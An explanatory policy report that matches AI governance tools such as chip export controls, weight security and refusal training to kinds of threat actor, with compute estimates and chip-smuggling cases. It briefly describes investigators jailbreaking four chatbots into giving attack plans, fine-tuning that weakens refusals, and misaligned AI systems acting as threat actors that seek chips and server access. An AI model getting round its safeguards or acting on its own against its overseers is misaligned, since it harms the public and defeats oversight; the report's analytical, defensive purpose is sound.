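# Which AI governance tools can address which threats

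## Who could cause harm with AI, and when does a policy tool reach them?

Many AI governance tools, whether laws, technical controls or company practices, work by withholding something. A government may refuse a licence to export computer chips, or a company may train its chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Such a tool can only affect people who need what it withholds and cannot easily get it elsewhere, and the people who might do harm with AI have very different needs. A state laboratory training a frontier model (one about as capable as the best in existence) needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and a large staff of engineers, while a lone person running a model from a public download site needs little more than a good computer. Because they depend on almost none of the same scarce resources, one tool rarely works against both.

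Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that when AI developers assess misuse before releasing a model, they routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or state them inconsistently. A finding that a model "could help make a weapon" means little unless we know whom it could help. The same is true of a claim that a policy would prevent the weapon.

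### What a model is, and how people get hold of one

Current AI models are large networks of simple calculating units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. To train a model, developers run enormous numbers of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took, though newer systems that work through long chains of intermediate steps use more. People in the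 field call computing power "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips multiplied by time.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run and alter the model, so where the weights are stored matters a great deal for policy. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and the host can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones: more people can access them, users can modify them more freely, users can run them on their own machines, the developer cannot take back access, and the developer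 has little ability to monitor how people use them.

The protections around a hosted model, called safeguards, include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, checks on account holders, and monitoring. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can weaken its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on chosen material).

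A developer can also copy a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because the method needs an existing teacher, it spreads capability but does not directly advance the frontier.

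Five tools come up often in debates about AI governance. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed chips or related technology to certain countries or buyers. On-chip mechanisms are features of a chip or its built-in software that report or restrict the chip's location or use. Weight security means protecting model weights from theft and leaks. Developer licensing would require a company to get official permission before it trains or releases certain models. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

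### The actors and what they need

A person or organisation that intends to cause harm with AI may need chips, model weights, access to a hosted model, skill, physical materials or legal permission. Very few need all six. The table shows roughly what eight kinds of actor need.

| Actor | Needs from outside | Usually has, or can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | Hosted access or open weights; skill; materials for a physical attack | Chips in bulk; legal permission |
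| Criminal or terrorist group | Hosted access or weights; a few skilled people; materials for a physical attack | Chips in bulk; legal permission |
| Company | Legal permission; hosted access, or chips if it trains its own models | Skill; lawful access to most materials |
| Middle-ranking state | Chips, or somebody else's weights; specialist skill | Materials; permission under its own law |
| Leading state | Chips in very large numbers | Skill; materials; models of its own |
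| Insider at a developer | A way to remove or alter weights unnoticed; chips to run what it removes | Skill; legitimate access to internal systems |
| The developer itself | A continuing supply of chips; legal permission | Weights; skill |
| AI system acting on its own | Chips to run on; its own weights or continued use of the host's servers; human help for most physical tasks | Skill at digital tasks |

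These rows are coarse. A fuller profile would use something like the six attributes Zhang proposes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The rows also don't show how much a real actor's needs vary with the task.

Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, is the best-documented case of a terrorist group using AI. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich reports on interviews with 27 former members, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. They said both main factions had set up special units to put commanders' questions to chatbots. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026), the units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms with help from Islamic State contacts abroad, and foreign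 trainers brought laptops to the camps and gave lessons. So the group needed accounts, a means of payment, a few laptops and some teaching, which is very different from what a state laboratory would need to buy.

States can also use hosted AI models, as well as buy chips. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a case in which attackers, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, reportedly carried out cyber-espionage with agents built on Claude, a model hosted by the American company Anthropic. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal, rather than only answering questions.) The attackers needed roughly what the Boko Haram units needed, a working account. But a state's uplift from an account differs from a novice's. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a model than with the other means available. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026),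 in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect states to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but point out that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills to turn information into action.

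Insiders pose a different problem because they already have access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches each kind of attacker to the defences that matter most against it. For insiders, these are narrow access rights, regular reviews of who holds them, and monitoring. For state-sponsored groups, they are vetting suppliers and protecting login systems. An organisation could therefore be well protected against one kind of attacker and poorly protected against the other.

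Whether something is legal matters most to people with a lasting identity and something to lose. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in political communication, found that fear of the law and of reputational damage held back domestic actors and people with a consistent online identity, but not actors who were abroad or could replace their identity.

The remaining actors, the developer and the AI system acting on its own, already have most of what the others lack. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI agents, systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended, as threat actors alongside terrorist organisations. The list covers only covert tampering with AI models, and it does not rank cybercriminals at the top because tampering earns little money compared with stealing weights or holding data to ransom. The threat an actor poses depends on the harm being considered,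 and cybercriminals might well top a list of likely weight thieves.

What an actor needs therefore also depends on the type of capability. Hacking happens entirely on computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and both criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations.

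Developing a biological weapon involves both computer-based work and laboratory work, and the laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill and the right materials. Trials reviewed by Chan and colleagues suggest that AI helps novices more with the computer-based work. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on part of the work of building a virus, though novices with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In another study, of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A later analysis argues that laboratory studies of this kind overstate how much the need for hands-on skill holds novices back.

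Mass deception needs fluent text and convincing images, which are now cheap, and then accounts and an audience, which are more expensive. Military use means building AI into weapons, intelligence work and command, and a force that relies on it every day needs a dependable supply of inference. Training a frontier model hurts nobody directly, but it is on the list because it gives whoever does it a source of all the other capabilities and requires far more chips than any of them.

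### Five questions for any tool

A policy tool reaches an actor if it denies, delays or exposes something the actor needs and cannot easily replace. To tell whether a particular tool reaches a particular actor, one has to answer five questions.

1. What does the tool deny? The answer should be a thing, such as chips, a copy of the weights, an answer from a chatbot or a permit. "Unsafe AI" will not do.
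2. Does this actor need it? Some actors have the thing already, and others have no use for it.
3. In what quantity? A rule that catches an order for 50,000 chips can miss an order for eight. And where the actor needs only one copy of a file, or one good answer, a single failure of the control is enough.
4. What substitutes exist? They might be older chips, a rival company's model, an open-weight model, a textbook or a hired expert. A substitute counts if this actor can afford it and get it in time.
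5. Does the tool deny, delay or only detect? A tool that detects needs someone behind it who can act on the information. Arrest is a serious prospect for a criminal and a remote one for a foreign intelligence service.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also ties its verdicts to actors. It rates twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage, and sorts adversaries into three tiers of capability and four roles: the developer, the deployer who serves the model to others, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds on top of it. Each rating is "a claim about a mechanism against a named adversary surface". The role matters because one actor can play several. For example, a state may develop models at home and be an ordinary customer of a foreign chatbot.

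### The right comparison

The fourth question is the easiest one to skip. A model that explains something dangerous looks alarming until one notices that the same explanation is in a library. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this point. They call the quantity of interest marginal risk, and it is at bottom a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk from everything else the actor could use

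Their framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps describe the risk and the defences that existed before open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not by itself show an increase in risk.

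They then worked through two cases and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image editing software had long made such pictures possible, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no particular skill make them of a specific person, even on a phone.

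The first of those answers is now less well supported. It relied on an absence of evidence in early 2024 and on an assumption that defenders would keep the better tools. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The later evidence covers hosted models as well as open ones, so it does not isolate what open weights add. Even so, anyone making the 2024 judgement today would need a new estimate of what open weights add.

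Properly measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools is hard. The usual method is an uplift study, a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one developer set its danger threshold at "material uplift" over other public tools but never specified how much uplift is material. Most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with existing alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

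The comparison has to include time and effort as well as facts. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of four popular chatbots. They succeeded with each in under twelve hours, using common tricks to get round the safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours, where the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Counting only new facts would put the marginal risk at zero, which seems plainly wrong. But without AI, an attacker would usually still attack in some other way. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think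 tank CSIS, and many groups prefer such methods because they are dependable.

The benefit of a control is likewise the harm that would have happened without it, minus the harm that still happens once the actor has switched to the next-best option. A control can work exactly as intended and still prevent very little harm if the next-best option works nearly as well for the actor as the first.

Marginal reasoning can miss risk that builds up gradually. If analysts compare each new model only with the one before it, every increase can look small while the total risk grows, so the choice of baseline and how long it stays fixed matter a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also exclude scenarios in which AI systems take over. Marginal risk is hard to estimate in those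 scenarios because the threat did not exist before AI, which leaves no baseline for comparison.

### Why delay can be worth having

A policy tool that only delays an actor can still reduce harm if defenders use the extra time. Suppose a new hacking capability appears and defenders need twelve months to repair the systems it threatens. If attackers get the capability immediately, they have twelve months of easy targets. If a control delays them by eight months and defenders spend that time on repairs, they have four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of defensive work under societal resilience, which includes stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats.

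A control that forces a terrorist group back to trial and error may also lead to its discovery, because extensive experimentation gives intelligence services more chances to penetrate the group, as CSIS notes. How long the control delays the group depends on the available substitutes. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. That lag gives a rough idea of how long a capability found only in hosted models will remain exclusive to them.

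### One example

One example pairs a narrow measure, a chatbot company closing an account it suspects of terrorist use, with a specific actor, one of the Boko Haram units.

The measure blocks the use of one hosted model through one account, but does not restrict chips or weights. The unit needs that access for its daily work, because its purpose is to put questions to chatbots, but the wider group fought for years without AI. According to HSToday, former members credited chatbots with stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by small units, but the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

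Lower-ranking fighters passed their questions up to commanders or the unit and got answers back, so a handful of accounts could serve a whole faction, and one might be enough if necessary. Former members named six different AI tools and described switching to another account when a company blocked one or when it became risky to use. They could also turn to their foreign trainers for help.

So closing the account delays this unit for about as long as it takes to open or switch to another. It may also help with detection, because the company can review the account's history and payments first, and the payments might lead to the helpers abroad. The answers to the second and fourth questions would be different for a novice with one account, no trainer and no second platform in mind. The answer to the fourth would also change for the unit if companies told one another whom they had blocked.

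## How much computing power does each kind of harm need?

No government can control every graphics card, so chip controls and compute-based rules are meant to stop or detect people who need a great deal of computing power. Some harmful uses of AI need that much, while others need almost none. Training a frontier model takes roughly a billion times as much computing as writing all the posts for a political botnet.

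The table gives rough figures for six uses. It assumes a chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training and a quarter as many when running models. The training rate is about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

| Use | Hardware | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 29,000 to 290,000 chips | 100 days |
| Running 10,000 agents | 400 to 4,500 chips | As long as they work |
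| Running one large open-weight model | 8 to 16 chips | As long as it is in use |
| Fine-tuning a mid-sized model on 1,000 examples | 1 chip | About six hours |
| Running a small model | A good laptop | As long as it is in use |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 1 chip | Under three hours |

### Training a frontier model

At 4×10^14 operations a second, one chip does about 3.46×10^19 operations a day. For a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 100 days, the sum is:

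5×10^26 ÷ (3.46×10^19 × 100) ≈ 145,000 chips

A smuggler who diverts a thousand chips has supplied 0.7 percent of that. On those chips alone the run would take about 40 years.

The figure of 5×10^26 FLOP is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it listed as the largest known training run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*, and a run of that size needs twice as many chips as Grok 4's. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. Those below 10^26 include models that advanced the frontier, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or a thousand chips for eight years.

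McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing needs. Their estimation methods may partly explain this. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers training compute from the model's performance, which will overstate the figure for any developer that gets unusually good results from each operation.

The disclosure matters for proposals to regulate AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements of that kind. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers most Claude models but probably not the largest. Nesov added that the important quantity is the compute needed for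 dangerous capabilities. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26. The arithmetic is correct, but inspectors would then be looking for 29,000 chips instead of 145,000, and for fewer still if the methods keep improving.

These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before. A state that cannot copy Anthropic's methods would have to find its own, so it would probably need more chips than the final run alone requires.

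### The same ability takes less compute each year

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In an analysis of 231 language models, Epoch AI found that this requirement had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months, which is a little under threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also estimated about threefold a year in *The Price of Progress*, based on the falling price of running open models after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. In a later review, Epoch AI considered a several-fold yearly reduction well supported and tenfold or more possible.

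The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least computing power, so it measures how fast the computing power needed to catch up falls. The 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and it deserves less confidence than the other estimates. Still, the assumed rate greatly affects how long a chip control can remain effective. The next table starts from a model trained on 145,000 chips for 100 days and shows what it would take to match that model later on the same kind of chip.

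| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 48,000 | 4.5 years |
| 10-fold | 14,500 | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 2,400 | 1.2 years |

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A chip control can therefore keep a rival state behind the leaders for a long time, which is useful if the danger is the rival having the best model. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a particular weapon, the control only delays the rival by the number of years in the right-hand column.

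### Running models and altering them

Running a trained model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, often a small share of the total. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. An agent running on a model of that size and continuously writing 50 tokens a second would use 4.5×10^13 operations a second. Ten thousand such agents would need about 4,500 chips. On an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters, the same number of agents would need about 400 chips.

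These numbers could easily be off by a factor of several, because agents also read long documents, and chips running models often wait on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index that compares inference hardware by arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips. Even so, 10,000 agents working for 100 days would use less than 1 percent of the operations in a 5×10^26 training run.

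The minimum hardware needed to run one copy of a large open-weight model depends on how much memory the model takes up. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to four bits, so it fits on one server. At eight bits per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs two servers.

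The thousand diverted chips would fill 125 eight-chip servers, enough to run 125 copies of the compressed model or about 60 of the fuller one. Each copy can answer many users at once, so by the estimate above the chips could run about 25,000 agents on the compressed model. They would still be fewer than one in 10,000 of the AI chips deployed worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 12 million H100s or more. Customs officers could therefore intercept almost all diverted chips and still miss enough for a large criminal operation.

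Fine-tuning takes even less computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, with five passes through the examples, therefore takes 9×10^18 operations, or about six hours on one chip. Adjusting every weight needs more memory than one chip has, so someone doing this would either spread the job over several chips for a shorter time or adjust only a small set of added weights. A limit on chip purchases would not affect someone who needs chips for only a few hours.

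### Small models and ordinary hardware

Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organisation, provides the most detailed estimates for the bottom of the range. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer devices once compressed.

Puri used the benchmark scores of more than 5,000 open models listed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each score was an average over six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Puri tracked how large a model had to be to reach each of several scores. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. That year probably ended around May 2025, when Puri consulted many of the paper's web sources. The best model on the list scored only 52 percent, so the data describe an older generation of models. Some developers may also have tuned their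 models to the tests.

Next, Puri estimated the computing behind four kinds of attack, using real cases to set their size:

- **Disinformation:** 50,000 to 100,000 short posts, modelled on a botnet that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
- **Phishing:** 2,500 to 25,000 emails to a company's staff, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking firm Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
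- **Voice cloning:** a live phone conversation in which software transcribes the victim's words, composes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice within a second or two.
- **Deepfakes:** about 100,000 fake nude images, modelled on the early spread of the DeepNude app.

Puri measured the computing and memory traffic for each step on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, then ran many simulations with different model sizes, message lengths and timescales. To allow for work left out, such as researching victims, Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold. Ten V100s still had more capacity than the upper estimate for every campaign, and they cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. Much of the estimated range fell within the capacity of a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, neither of which was under export control.

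Generating the text for the whole botnet would take between 10^16 and 6×10^17 operations on Puri's assumptions, before the tenfold margin. One modern chip could generate the text in under two hours.

Puri did not carry out any of these attacks, and acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough for all of them. As some evidence that they are, Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The estimates also leave out fine-tuning of voice models, and the phishing case assumes the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts. Getting that access, or building an audience for 13,000 fake accounts, may well be harder than generating the text, and chip controls do not address either problem.

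### Why a lower threshold would not help

Governments could try to catch these campaigns by lowering the amount of compute at which a rule applies. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute behind five ordinary uses of AI, and concluded that each needs more than any of the attacks. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper puts a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre at no more than 10^14 operations and a day of email screening at a 1,000-person firm at no more than 10^15, both well below the botnet. Four hours of object recognition for a self-driving car falls within the botnet's range. Training a recommendation engine on a standard advertising dataset takes more than the botnet, at 10^18 to 10^19 operations.

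The email figure appears to contain a mistake. A thousand employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, gives 10 million tokens, but the paper uses 800,000. Correcting this raises the estimate for screening the emails to about 10^16, roughly the same as for the smallest version of the botnet.

Puri's practical conclusion requires only that some harmful and harmless jobs use similar amounts of computing power, and many do. A threshold low enough to catch the botnet would also catch advertisers, carmakers and university laboratories, so regulators would have to look through a vast number of harmless jobs to find a few harmful ones.

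### Biology models

The figures above apply to chatbots that explain biology, since these are general language models. Specialised biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead and are much smaller than frontier chatbots. According to NVIDIA, the largest version of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, was trained on 2,048 H100s. SynBioBeta's *Evo2* says the training took several months. If that means three months at the training rate used above, the total is about 6×10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of a 5×10^26 run. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, so about 14 H100s could have trained AlphaFold in the same few months.

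Biology models also haven't been growing the way chatbots have. Villalobos and Atanasov, who catalogued more than 360 biology models for Epoch AI, found that their scale grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and that this growth then slowed markedly.

Running such a model takes very little computing power. Puri estimates that AlphaFold needs 10^17 to 10^18 operations to predict the structures of 559 proteins. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that a rule written for very large chatbots could miss these tools entirely. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to close this gap with a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences (Epoch AI, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*). That threshold would have covered training Evo 2 but not running a finished copy. GovAI is concerned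 that some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible, rather than help novices carry out existing ones. Skilled biologists are best placed to use the tools this way, and they would need a laboratory far more than they would need chips.

### Does scale still matter?

Puri accepts the objection that compute controls at least stop attackers from scaling up, but only for some threats, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. A state that analyses every camera feed in a country all day needs chips in proportion to the number of cameras. But the Brexit botnet was small and still drew wide attention, and someone designing a pathogen might need only one good answer.

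Large fleets of hacking agents are a harder case, because more agents can attack more targets at once. With the 40-billion-parameter model, one eight-chip server supports about 200 agents, and a thousand chips support about 25,000. An attacker who loses nine-tenths of their chips also loses nine-tenths of the fleet, and can do much less in a day.

How much harm is prevented by limiting an attacker's computing power depends on whether the attacker can wait. Two hundred agents working for 50 days can do as much as 10,000 agents working for one. The delay may not matter much to a thief going through a long list of poorly defended companies. It matters a great deal when a newly discovered flaw affects thousands of systems and their owners are hurrying to repair them, because 200 agents will reach most of the systems after they have been repaired.

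The protection also weakens over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so the number of chips needed falls more slowly than the price. If that number fell only threefold a year, the 400 chips needed to run 10,000 agents would drop to about 45, or six servers, in two years.

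## Whom do export controls on AI chips constrain?

US export controls mostly affect Chinese companies that train and run large AI models, because those companies need far more advanced chips than China can make. The controls make chips harder and riskier to get, but a great many still reach China. The controls affect armed forces less, and criminals, terrorists and novices hardly at all.

### How the controls work

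In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, lists the items that need an export licence and grants or refuses the licences. It reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them, and decides others case by case.

Whether a data-centre chip is on the list depends mainly on its speed. The bureau's main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

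TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

The current system began on 7 October 2022 with a rule on advanced chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. It also applied to foreign factories. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary, explains that this was possible because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States.

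CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two weaknesses in the 2022 rule. Buyers could make up for slower chips by using more of them. The rule also relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with one another, and a manufacturer could understate that speed or sell chips with adjustable links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with total processing performance (TPP) and a measure of speed per unit of chip area. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries.

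The obvious substitute for an American chip is a Chinese one, which is why the US also restricts chipmaking machines. The most important are lithography machines, which print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The bureau tightened these controls in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the US also blacklisted 140 more organisations and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt similar controls. The machine controls have not stopped Chinese progress altogether. In September 2023 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the US had set its threshold at 14 to 16 nanometres. (Smaller numbers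 mean denser circuits.)

### Looser in January, tighter in November

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's speed but has more memory, falls within both limits, while the newer B200 exceeds them.

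The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

This relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so under the rules it could get them more easily in China than in Malaysia.

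The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the headquarters rule still applied. Some exporters had doubted this because the Biden administration had moved the rule into a wider regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

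A Chinese company could not buy a B200, but it could still rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company iFlytek took advantage of this to rent Nvidia A100s, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

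The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the remote rental of advanced chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will review applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it considers less of a threat.

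"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this total can come from one data centre or from several that share work over a network. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

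The bureau's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The threshold suits that aim well, because twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, which would take ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold is less suited to limiting the use of finished models. The same 760 chips could run about 19,000 agents on an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres, because separate groups of agents don't need to share a network, unlike the chips in a training run. The bureau might well treat that as evasion if it detected the arrangement.

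The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. A Malaysian university therefore now needs permission for advanced chips because other buyers in Malaysia have diverted theirs.

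### How restricted chips reach China

The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four smuggling cases. In each, prosecutors allege that a company bought the chips under false pretences and sent them to China through other countries, usually in Southeast Asia. A Tampa firm, Janford Realtor, exported 400 A100s. A Texas firm labelled its Nvidia chips "adapter modules". In the largest case, three people sold $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million of them on to China. Dennis puts the total for the four cases at about $974 million, a rough sum because it counts the value of the goods in three cases and wire payments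 in the fourth.

Customs records may give a fuller picture of smuggling than prosecutions, which cover only what investigators have found. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling.

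*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses trade records from several countries to estimate that at least $11 billion of AI hardware reached China in 2026. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but not as a shipment to China in Taiwan's. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but Indonesian and Malaysian shipments in 2026 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and only AI servers cost that much. The paper calls the public figures "infallible", which is too strong for an inference from average prices, though the prices are hard to explain otherwise.

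The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). This was generally legal at the time if the servers' owner was not Chinese, although Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral.

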